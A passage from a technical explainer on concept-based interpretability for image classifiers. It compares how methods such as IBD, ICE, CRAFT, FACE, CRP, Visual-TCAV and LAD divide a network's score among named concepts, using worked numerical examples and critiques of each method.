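The entropy is zero if one filter makes the whole contribution, and reaches its maximum, ln n, if all n filters contribute equally. For VGG-16, the entropy was 4.39 without the prior and 5.93 with it, out of a maximum of ln 512 = 6.24. Raising e to these powers gives the number of equally contributing filters that would produce the same entropy, which is 81 without the prior and 377 with it.

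An explainer that gave every filter the same contribution for every image would get a perfect entropy, even if those contributions were wrong. True contributions may be uneven, since Melander and colleagues found that contributions in ResNet-50 were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Chen and colleagues themselves call the entropy an indirect measure that is not directly related to the true explanation.

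The published version replaces it with a measure of how much uncertainty about the true filter contributions remains once the explainer's are known. However, the "true" contributions in the calculation are the prior weights times the concept strengths, rescaled, so the measure reflects how closely the explainer matches the weights it was trained to match. An explainer trained without the prior could hardly score better than one trained with it.

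A very even spread of contributions across filters would also make the explanations of parts less informative, because a part's total would depend mainly on how many filters are labelled with it. In the bird network that Zhang's group labelled by hand, the torso had more filters than any other part, and it also contributed the most in the bird explanation above. These may be different networks, so this match is only suggestive.

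In the preprint, Chen and colleagues report that different images of an animal had similar explanations. They conclude that the CNN used similar parts each time, and Grad-CAM maps seemed consistent with this. But the explanations would also be similar if the percentages depended largely on the number of filters per part. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea behind using separate weights for each image, which was that the network recognises standing birds by their heads and flying birds by their wings.

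### Explaining one face attribute by 39 others

The second experiment used CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "goatee" and "wavy hair". Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to predict all 40 attributes, then explained one of them using the other 39. They chose "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young" as targets because these describe the whole face, while most of the other attributes are more local. The weights could be negative this time, and the prior came from the 4,096 activations of the first fully connected layer. This performer was an ordinary network with no special part filters, so explaining it did not affect its accuracy.

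For one face, the most important reasons for a high "attractive" score were that the picture was not blurry and that the person was young, not chubby and without gray hair. Blurriness is a property of the photograph, not the face. If this explanation is right, it points to a flaw in the network that a heatmap would be unlikely to reveal, because blur has no particular location.

The explainers lost more accuracy here than in the animal experiment:

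| Accuracy (%) | Attractive | Heavy makeup | Male | Young | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performer | 81.5 | 92.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| Explainer, 2018 preprint | 74.9 | 88.9 | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| Explainer, 2019 published version | 76.8 | 90.0 | 97.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |

The value of β was 0.2 in the preprint and 3,000 in the published paper. Bias-interpreting was barely a problem in either version. In the preprint, the prior raised the entropy only from 3.14 to 3.20, equivalent to going from 23 equally used attributes to 25.

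Chen and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to information missing from the 39 attributes. But under the formula, a single attribute can produce any score if its weight can take any value. If the score is 10 and the "goatee" output is −2, a weight of −5 fits perfectly. Part of the gap must therefore come from the explainer failing to find suitable weights for new images. The attributes seem to help it, because the fit got worse when Chen and colleagues used a smaller random selection. Even so, closing the gap completely would not show that the attributes account for the score.

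A more basic problem with the face explanations is that "goatee" and "attractive" are both final outputs of the network. Neither feeds into the other, so deleting the "goatee" output wouldn't change the "attractive" score. The weights describe how the two outputs change together when their shared features change, but this doesn't mean that the network used the absence of a goatee to reach its score. The explanation therefore fails the second of the four criteria for a semantic explanation. It also can't be checked by deleting concepts, so the published test for faces relies on the "true" contributions built from the prior weights.

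The names of the concepts are also less reliable than they look. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two disagreed about "attractive" on 377, "heavy makeup" on 181, "young" on 169 and "male" on 23. They disagreed about "goatee" on only 16, but when Wu and colleagues checked a sample of 500 faces that CelebA marks as having a goatee, they judged 57.4% of the labels wrong, possibly because short facial hair is ambiguous. An output trained on such labels may respond to something much broader than a goatee.

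### Explaining one network with a larger one

In both experiments, the explainer was a 152-layer ResNet that took the performer's top feature map as input, rather than the photograph. VGG-16 computes a score from that feature map with only three more layers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer is a black box, but argue that the explanation is still transparent because it is a sum. Readers can check the addition but can't see why the head got a weight of 3 instead of 1, and the example with strengths 2 and 4 shows how much the explanation depends on that weight. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, classifies the method as model distillation, which means approximating a network with a more interpretable model. That description fits the sum better than it fits the network that computes the weights.

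Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that the step from concepts to output should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a person must do to connect the two. A complex step, they write, "just shifts the interpretation issue downstream". *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) makes a similar point about networks that compute concept weights for their own predictions, and requires the weights to change little between similar inputs.

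Later methods also use a second network. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) extends distillation through concepts to any black-box classifier. One model predicts the concepts, and another reproduces the classifier's output from them. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains an explainer to estimate Shapley values in a single pass, which is orders of magnitude faster than computing them separately for each input.

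FastSHAP avoids the problem of many equally good answers because its targets, the Shapley values, are defined in advance, with exactly one for each feature. One can therefore check the explainer's output against a slower calculation of the same values.

Shapley values are still only one way to define the right division. If two features together add less to the score than the sum of their separate contributions, Shapley values split the overlap equally. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared Shapley, gradient-based, distilled and partial-dependence explanations and found that they handle such interactions differently. Chen and colleagues' explainer has no equivalent definition, so its division depends largely on the prior.

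## Dividing a score among directions in the network's feature space

Chen and colleagues had to train an explainer because the layers above VGG-16's top filters treat each image differently. Many later CNNs have almost nothing above those filters. A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages straight to one fully connected layer, so the score of a class is

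score = w(1)·a(1) + w(2)·a(2) + … + w(D)·a(D) + b

Here a(d) is the average activation of filter d, w(d) is a weight that the network learned in training, and b is a constant. The weights are the same for every image, and anyone with access to the network can look them up. Filter d therefore contributes exactly w(d)·a(d) to the score, and no second network is needed to estimate its contribution.

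The filters still have no names. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them in this layer, and many respond to a mixture of things. One remedy is to regroup the filters into directions that people are more likely to recognise, and to divide the same score among those directions.

### Writing a class as a sum of labelled concepts

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduce IBD, a method that starts from 660 human-labelled objects and parts in Broden, the collection of outlined images used in Network Dissection. For each of these concepts, they train a linear classifier to recognise it from the activations at a single position in the top feature maps. The classifier's weights, centred and rescaled to length one, give the concept's direction q, much like a concept activation vector.

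IBD then treats the weights of a class as a vector w and rebuilds it from these directions:

w = s₁·q₁ + s₂·q₂ + … + sₙ·qₙ + r

Each s is a coefficient, and the residual r is the part of w that the chosen concepts can't rebuild. A greedy search adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual and recalculating all the coefficients at each step. Zhou, Sun and colleagues require the coefficients to be positive because they consider negated concepts harder to understand.

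Taking the dot product of both sides with the image's activations a, and adding b, gives

score = s₁·(q₁·a) + s₂·(q₂·a) + … + sₙ·(qₙ·a) + r·a + b

The coefficient s measures how much the class depends on a concept in general, and q·a measures how strongly the concept is present in this photograph. A term can still be negative if the activations point away from the concept. Each term also has its own heatmap, because averaging over positions is linear. Together with the residual's map, these heatmaps add up to the CAM heatmap.

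For a photograph of a topiary garden, the largest contributions were:

- hedge 20.99%
- palm 7.57%
- tail 6.60%
- brush 5.72%
- sculpture 5.17%
- sheep 4.53%
- flower 3.44%
- residual 45.97%

This explanation nominally meets all four criteria. It has names, amounts for one image, a direct link to the network's weights and a stated remainder. But the remainder is large, and the topiary garden seems to be one of the better cases. For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the mean remainder was 65.9%.

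"Tail" and "sheep" are unexpected in a garden, but they may be real evidence because topiary often takes the shape of animals. However, the search chooses among the 660 directions only by how close they bring the sum to the class weights. If the network relies on something that isn't on the list, the search can choose a listed concept with an overlapping direction instead.

The same doubt applies when IBD seems to expose a flaw in the network. VGG-16 correctly recognised one photograph as a crosswalk and another as a market, but IBD listed "airplane" among the main reasons for the first and "sofa" among those for the second. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons, but Broden may also have had no better label for what the network detected.

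IBD is less suited to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers above its top filters. For such networks, IBD decomposes the average gradients that Grad-CAM uses, separately for each image. The terms then divide up the Grad-CAM heatmap and no longer add up exactly to the score.

### Finding directions by factoring the activations

An analyst can avoid Broden's limits by looking for directions in the activations themselves. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, call their version of this ICE. (They are a different group from Quanshi Zhang's.) ICE collects the activations at every position in many images of one class, and stacks them into a table V with one row per position and one column per filter. It then approximates this table as a product of two much smaller ones:

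V = S·P + U

Each row of P is a direction, S holds the strength of each direction at each position, and U is the error. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds the S and P with no negative entries that make U as small as possible. The analyst chooses the number of directions in advance.

For a new image, ICE keeps the directions fixed and works out their strengths. Suppose s̄ᵢ is the average strength of direction pᵢ over the image, and ū is the average error. The score is then

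score = s̄₁·(p₁·w) + s̄₂·(p₂·w) + … + ū·w + b

The product pᵢ·w is the weight of a concept for the class, and s̄ᵢ·(pᵢ·w) is its contribution. The contribution is again exact if the layer above is linear. In an earlier layer, a concept's weight changes from image to image, so ICE can only use an average.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) uses no negative numbers, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. Its concepts can only add to an activation pattern and can't cancel one another, which should make them easier to recognise. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers and rebuilds the activations very efficiently, and with clustering, which assigns each position wholly to one concept.

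PCA preserved the network's predictions best, with NMF close behind and clustering last, but people found PCA's directions the hardest to recognise. In a study, 157 participants each saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region showed, with example images representing each concept. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they chose correctly 74.4% of the time with NMF, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

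NMF clearly beat PCA on all three networks in the study, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant on only one. The study supports NMF as a way to find recognisable directions, but it can't show that the network uses them. The choice of directions also affects how the score is divided, as it did when the toy network's filters were rotated.

### Why two exact divisions can disagree

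Suppose the last layer has two filters, with activations (3, 2) for some image. The class weights are (0.5, 1) and b is zero, so the score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 3.5.

One possible pair of directions is (1, 0) and (1, 1). The activations are 1 times the first direction plus 2 times the second. The weights for the class are 0.5 for the first direction and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the second, so the directions contribute 0.5 and 3 to the class score.

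Another pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two filters themselves. The activations are then 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, and the contributions are 1.5 and 2.

Both divisions add up exactly to the score. The first assigns 86% of it to one concept, while the second splits it fairly evenly. The direction (1, 0) belongs to both pairs, yet it contributes 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. If someone had labelled this direction "fur", the amount credited to fur would depend on which other concepts were on the list.

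It also matters whether a method splits the activations, as ICE does, or the weights, as IBD does. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights (0.5, 1) are −0.5 times the first plus 1 times the second. The dot products of the two directions with the activations are 3 and 5, so the contributions are −1.5 and 5. If the coefficients have to be positive, the best fit uses only the second direction, with a coefficient of 0.75:

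| What is split | Directions | First concept | Second concept | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Activations | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Weights | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | −1.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Weights, positive coefficients only | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 3.75 | −0.25 |

Every row adds up to 3.5. Depending on the row, the first concept counts for the class, counts against it or plays no part.

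The last three rows differ only because the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not perpendicular. With a full set of perpendicular directions, splitting the activations gives the same result as splitting the weights. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) search for such a set in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. They reason that an image patch usually shows only one of several mutually exclusive things, such as a car, a plane or the sky. Their method therefore rotates the feature space until only a few directions are strongly active at each position.

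That gives a principled way to choose among rotations, but the directions for real concepts need not be perpendicular. If most cars in the training images are red, the directions for "car" and "red" may lie close together. The rotated directions also have no names, so someone has to label them afterwards, as with filters.

More images can narrow the choice of directions in NMF. An image with activations (1, 3) would rule out the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1), since rebuilding it would take −2 times the first direction. But if the first filter were always at least as active as the second, both pairs would fit every image perfectly. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *CRAFT* that the factorisation is generally not unique.

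### Measuring importance by changing the concepts

CRAFT applies NMF to crops of images that the network assigns to one class. It includes misclassified images because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. As in ICE, the directions stay fixed for a new image, and non-negative least squares gives their strengths.

Sometimes people can't make sense of a concept because the layer has already merged several things into one. CRAFT then takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factors their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. When Fel and colleagues asked people whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept, about three in four chose the sub-concept.

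To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the network's output. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the output involves each concept. This share is called the total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only concept i changes) / (total variance of the output)

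For a single image and a linear last layer, the index equals the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions. In the example above, contributions of 0.5 and 3 become 3% and 97%, and contributions of 1.5 and 2 become 36% and 64%. Squaring exaggerates the largest contribution. It also removes the sign, so contributions of +3 and −3 would both get 50%, although one counts for the class and the other against it.

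A Sobol index therefore ranks concepts well, but it doesn't measure how many points each one added to the score. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the network's output fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with a ranking by TCAV scores.

One example in the CRAFT paper is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon, which a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. A saliency map did not clearly show why. CRAFT's two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. This plausibly explains the mistake, but people named the concepts by looking at image crops in which each one was strong. The second concept might equally be "bulky white fabric", which would make the mistake look less strange.

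### Making the directions preserve the prediction

NMF approximates the activations and gives equal errors in different filters the same weight, even though they don't affect the network's score equally. In the two-filter example, an error in the second filter changes the score twice as much as the same error in the first.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, show that rebuilding a network's activations from such directions can change many of its predictions. They took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the activations with rebuilt ones and had the last layer classify the images again. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40% with CRAFT's directions. An explanation built on these directions would therefore often give reasons for a prediction that the network hadn't made.

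FACE adds a second term to the NMF objective:

Loss = ½·‖A − S·P‖² + λ·KL( h(A) ‖ h(S·P) )

A holds the original activations, S·P holds the rebuilt ones, and h gives the class probabilities that the last layer computes from either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

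The results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes show that the two aims really do differ:

| Method | Error in the activations | KL divergence of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

Although ICE reconstructed the activations best, it was the worst at preserving the predictions. FACE's advantage over CRAFT is small here but was larger on a second network, MobileNetV2, where it reduced the divergence from 0.400 to 0.221. On ImageNet and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the concepts became less faithful once λ exceeded about 1,000.

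The new term makes the rebuilt activations produce the right prediction but, like Chen and colleagues' distillation loss, it doesn't determine how to divide that prediction among concepts. Both pairs of directions in the two-filter example have a KL divergence of zero.

This makes some of the conclusions in *FACE* too strong. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT ranked a concept resembling the head first, while FACE put fur on the body first. For a network that recognises hair colour, CRAFT's main concept for "gray hair" was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. They may be right, since people with grey hair tend to have older faces. FACE preserves predictions better, but that doesn't prove their conclusion, because another set of directions could preserve them equally well and attribute more of the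 score to the hair.

FACE also finds and ranks its concepts for a whole class. As in CRAFT, one can calculate how strongly each concept is present in a single photograph, but the published ranking for rabbits applies to the class as a whole.

### Passing the score back through chosen channels

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) keeps the network's own channels as units and traces the score backwards through them. Its method, CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the saliency method that ConEx also uses. CRP doesn't need a linear last layer, so it can explain both VGG-16 and a ResNet.

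The process starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the class score. Each unit j then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

R(i←j) = [ a(i)·w(i,j) / z(j) ] · R(j)

Here a(i) is the activation of the lower unit i, w(i,j) is the weight connecting it to unit j, and z(j) is the sum of a·w over all of j's inputs. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to z(j), they receive 4.5 and 1.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. For the standing bird in the toy network, this basic rule gives the head +12 and the wing −3, the same as gradient times activation. CRP also works with modified rules, which can give different amounts.

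CRP adds a mask to this process. When the relevance reaches a chosen layer, CRP sets it to zero in every channel except one, then propagates the remaining relevance down to the pixels. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone, and its values sum to the channel's contribution to the score.

Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. An ordinary saliency map highlighted mainly the head, as it did for almost every bird they tried. CRP attributed the prediction to channels that seemed to respond to dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes. The dots, which cover the bird's body, contributed most. Someone who saw only the saliency map would probably have guessed that the network recognised the bird by its head.

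The signs of the relevance scores are informative too. Four channels in one VGG-16 all activated on buttons, whether the photograph showed a laptop or a remote control. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. From activations alone, these channels would have seemed redundant.

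To find out what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues look at the images in which it was most relevant to a prediction, instead of those that activate it most. In one case, a group of channels seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images in which they were most relevant showed that the network used the channels to detect writing, including a watermark on many photographs of safes.

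They then switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The network became less confident but could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. One of these channels also helped the network recognise other classes with watermarked photographs, such as whistles and mops. The same channel was legitimately used to detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so a name like "watermark" would be accurate for only some predictions.

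Achtibat and colleagues describe the names they give to concepts as subjective. *CE-FAM* makes a related criticism of CRP and CRAFT, that they show people examples of a concept but don't put it into words.

### Estimating the influence of a chosen concept

An analyst can start from a concept they have already named. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) turns TCAV's class-level test into a measurement for one image. It computes a vector for a concept such as spots as a difference of averages, then averages that vector over all positions to get one number per filter.

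Two calculations follow. The first multiplies each feature map of the new image by its filter's number and adds the maps together, which shows where the network detects spots. The second applies integrated gradients to the feature maps, starting from a baseline of zeros, to find how much each activation contributed to the class score. The concept's attribution is then

attribution = Σ map(h,w) · Σ p(d) · IG(h,w,d)

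with the outer sum over positions and the inner one over filters. The map and the filter numbers p(d) both lie between 0 and 1, so an activation counts fully only if it is in the right place and belongs to a filter closely tied to the concept.

In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian. The "spotted" direction accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score, which explains the mistake better than a heatmap over the animal's body would.

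A Visual-TCAV attribution is a share of the evidence in favour of the class, not of the score, because the method discards all negative contributions and rescales the positive ones before it calculates the attribution. If the positive contributions to "dalmatian" add up to 12 and the negative ones to −4, the score rises by 8. If spots contribute 7, their attribution is 7/12, or 58%, although 7 is 88% of the rise.

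As with ConEx's weights, the attributions of overlapping concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can't be added up. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this and don't guarantee that the chosen concepts cover everything the network used.

They tested the method with a variant of Kim and colleagues' experiment with written words. They trained five networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, varying the share of images that carried a small tag with the class's initial from none to all. They then showed each network photographs with the wrong tags to see whether its accuracy collapsed. For cucumbers, the attribution to the cucumber itself fell along with accuracy, but the TCAV scores did not track this change.

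The network trained only on tagged images classified an image as a zebra whenever it had no "C" or "T" tag, whether or not it had a "Z" tag. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no credit for these predictions. But it can't express the real reason, which was the absence of the other two tags. The decision modes in Quanshi Zhang's trees can't express this either.

### Fixing the names before finding the directions

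ICE, CRAFT and FACE find directions first and leave people to name them. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition or LAD, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove near-duplicates and descriptions that contain the name of the class.
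2. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, locates each description. LAD draws a small red circle at one position in the image, asks CLIP how well the picture now matches "a photo of pointy ears", and repeats this for every position on a 7 by 7 grid.
3. These scores become the table of strengths S. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only the directions P that best rebuild the network's activations.
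4. For a new image, LAD keeps the directions fixed and calculates their strengths from the network's activations. It no longer needs CLIP.

Each direction belongs to one column of S, so it has a name from the start. The explained network stays unchanged. *CE-FAM* also takes its names from CLIP, but it adds a branch to the network and trains it to reproduce CLIP's description of an image. It then measures a concept's contribution by masking the channels most closely tied to that concept and recording how far the class probability falls.

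Akash and colleagues compared LAD with the NMF methods on 500 ImageNet classes and 364 types of scene from the Places365 dataset. Insertion measures how fast the network's accuracy returns when one adds concepts to a blank activation, most important first. Deletion measures how fast accuracy falls when one removes them in the same order. Higher is better for both:

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
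|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD did best on insertion and FACE on deletion. Starting with named concepts therefore did little to reduce performance in these tests. With 50 concepts per class instead of 25, LAD's deletion score on ImageNet rose to 0.953, although a list of 50 concepts is harder to read.

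When Akash and colleagues let NMF learn the strengths instead of fixing them with CLIP, the deletion score on ImageNet dropped from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the network. But the change removed both the strengths' connection to language and their fixed values, so either could explain the drop. Strengths fixed by unrelated phrases would be a better control. FACE's deletion score of 0.939 also shows that directions can do well on this test without language.

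LAD's names for its directions are less reliable than its design suggests, because CLIP's scores tie each direction to a description only while LAD is learning the directions. When LAD explains a new image, nothing makes the "pointy ears" direction respond only to pointy ears. The heatmaps provide a partial check on the names. For electric guitars, the "maple neck" heatmaps consistently highlighted the neck, while those for FACE's leading direction highlighted different parts of the guitar in different images. For photographs of skin lesions, the heatmaps for "fluid filled" and "thin membrane" formed a ring around the edge of the lesion, and LAD's deletion score was only 0.418.

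The deletion score was 0.02 on a vision transformer. The transformer bases its prediction on a separate summary vector that already contains information from the whole image, so removing concepts from individual patches hardly changes the prediction. The heatmaps were also poor. The one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded", which is not a visible trait, covered the rocks and water around a crocodile.

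LAD also gives each named concept a percentage for the individual photograph. These percentages look like contributions to the prediction, but they measure something else. The share of concept k is

share(k) = ‖S(k)‖·‖P(k)‖ / Σ ‖S(j)‖·‖P(j)‖

where ‖S(k)‖ is the overall strength of the concept in the image, ‖P(k)‖ is the length of its direction, and the sum runs over all concepts. The weights of the class don't appear anywhere in this formula. It describes how much of the rebuilt activations belongs to each concept, not how much of the score.

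In the two-filter example with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the strengths are 1 and 2 and the lengths are 1 and 1.41. LAD's shares would be 26% and 74%, while the contributions to the score are 14% and 86%. The gap is much wider for a class with weights (0.5, −0.5), where the second direction contributes nothing to the score but still has a share of 74%. The shares also can't be negative, so a concept that counts against the class looks like support for it. Replacing ‖P(k)‖ with the dot product of the direction and the class weights, and ‖S(k)‖ with the concept's average strength, would turn the shares into signed contributions like those in ICE.

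## What the concepts leave unexplained, and networks built to leave nothing over

In the explanation of the topiary garden, 46% of the score was not attributed to any concept. Reporting such a large remainder is honest, but readers can't tell from the figure alone what else the network used, or whether a longer list of concepts would have captured it.

### What labels alone can reproduce

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first tests how well human labels can predict the output of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. It runs the network on about 19,700 photographs from ADE20k, a dataset in which people have marked objects and parts, and turns each photograph into 112 yes-or-no answers, such as whether it shows a sky, a floor or a bed. It then trains a linear model to predict the network's chosen class from these answers, using a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero to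 keep the explanation short.

Using six labels, the linear model agreed with the network on whether a scene was indoor or outdoor for 95.7% of photographs. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) counted towards "outdoor", while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) counted towards "indoor". To find the highest agreement they could expect, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained another linear model on the network's last-layer activations. It reached 97.7%, short of 100% at least partly because ADE20k differs from the photographs used to train the network.

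With 16 scene types, agreement fell to 46.2%, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The labels reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" predictions but only 14.2% of its "workplace" predictions, and for seven of the 16 types they reproduced none. ADE20k contains many homes, so overall agreement would probably be lower on a balanced set of photographs.

For the full set of 365 scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues switched to the 660 concepts IBD uses. They looked at the 121 scenes the network predicted more than 25 times. The labels never led to the right prediction for 46 of them, including arcades and the outsides of hotels. The labels reproduced more than 80% of the predictions for only eight scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets.

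As with the extracted rules, high agreement wouldn't prove that the network used these labels. Low agreement is more informative because it shows that adding up the labels isn't enough to explain the predictions.

ELUDE then fills the gap with unlabelled features. Each is a weighted sum of the network's last-layer activations, and the explanation becomes

class score = (weights × labels) + (weights × unlabelled features)

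Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the labels first, freeze their weights, and then fit the unlabelled features to what is left. If both were trained together, the unlabelled features could copy the network's own last layer and make the labels redundant. They also limit the number of unlabelled features. For the 16 types of scene, four features raised agreement above 70% and eight raised it above 75%, close to the ceiling. The 365-scene network needed 32 features to pass 65% and 64 to pass 70%.

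People can then look at the photographs in which each feature is strongest. Some features seemed to respond to castle-like buildings, shop windows or golf courses, and an analyst could add these to the list of labels. When the method allowed only one or two features, those features had no recognisable theme, perhaps because each had to cover several things.

The remainder has only eight features, but they account for the rise from 46% to 75%. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against calling a network interpretable just because its unexplained part has few dimensions. In a later paper, *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), they made understandability and faithfulness adjustable objectives and found that increasing understandability reduced faithfulness.

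### What completeness guarantees

Methods such as ICE find concepts in the activations instead of starting from labels. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, worked out limits on how much such methods can miss. They describe each method as an encoder, which turns activations into concept strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. They then define three errors over a set of images:

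- The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the typical difference between the network's output from the real activations and its output from the rebuilt ones.
- The completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the network's output from the concept strengths.

The three errors are related as follows:

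completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the strengths and running the rest of the network is one way to predict the output, and the best way can't be worse. In the second, L is the most the output can change when the activations move by a distance of one. For a single class score and a linear last layer, L is the length of the class's weight vector.

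In the two-filter example, the activations are (3, 2), the weights are (0.5, 1), the score is 3.5 and L is about 1.12. If a method rebuilds the activations as (3.1, 2.2), they are off by a distance of about 0.22 and the score rises by 0.25 to 3.75, the largest change the inequality allows for that distance. If it rebuilds them as (3.2, 1.9), the distance is the same but the score stays at 3.5.

Real errors are more like the second case. Kůr and colleagues tested five methods on a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit when they used the activations after averaging over positions, and about a tenth when they used the activations before averaging, since errors at different positions partly cancel. Replacing the decoder and the last layer with a newly trained function reduced the error by at most about 9%, so as far as they could tell, most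 of the loss came from the concept strengths.

The framework also shows when contributions add up. If the reconstructed score is an affine function of the concept strengths, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, then a concept's contribution is the same whether one measures it by adding the concept to an empty representation, removing it from the full one, or multiplying its strength by its gradient. The contributions and the constant then sum exactly to the reconstructed score, but not necessarily to the network's actual score. In the example above, they could add up to 3.75 when the network's score was 3.5.

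If the later part isn't affine, the three measures can disagree. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit for this case too, based on how sharply the function curves. But with a non-linear decoder, the limit was two to three orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so it has little practical use.

A set of concepts can be complete without being meaningful. The 2,048 unnamed filters in the last layer of a ResNet-50 are a complete set, and so is any rotation of them. Even a single "concept" whose strength equals the class score has a completeness error of zero for that score, though it explains nothing. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

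### Networks that compute their own sum

A designer can avoid the remainder altogether by making the network calculate its score from concepts. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* proposes networks of the form

score(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

where one part of the network computes the concepts h and another computes their weights θ for each image. Chen and colleagues' explainer has almost the same form, but its sum missed the performer's score by 4% to 5% of the range on average. In a self-explaining network, the sum is the prediction, so there is nothing for it to miss.

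As with Chen and colleagues' explainer, though, an exact sum is easy to get if the weights can take any value. The paper therefore sets five conditions. The terms must combine without interacting, a larger term must never lower the score, the weights must change slowly as the concepts change, the concepts must be interpretable, and there must be few of them.

To keep the weights stable, training adds a penalty:

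penalty = ‖ ∇score(x) − θ(x)·J(x) ‖

Here ∇score(x) is the gradient with respect to the input, and J(x) contains the rate at which each concept changes with each input value. The penalty is zero when θ matches the effect of small changes in the concepts on the score. If a network has one concept h whose weight is also h, its score is h². At h = 3, the weight is 3 and the contribution is 9, but a small increase in h raises the score at a rate of 6, twice the weight. The penalty discourages this mismatch.

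The concepts are harder to control. If no expert supplies them, the network learns them by trying to rebuild the image from the strengths of a few concepts. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training images in which it is strongest, but the penalty on θ does not ensure that their interpretations are correct. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens, and another seemed to represent stylised twos.

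### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

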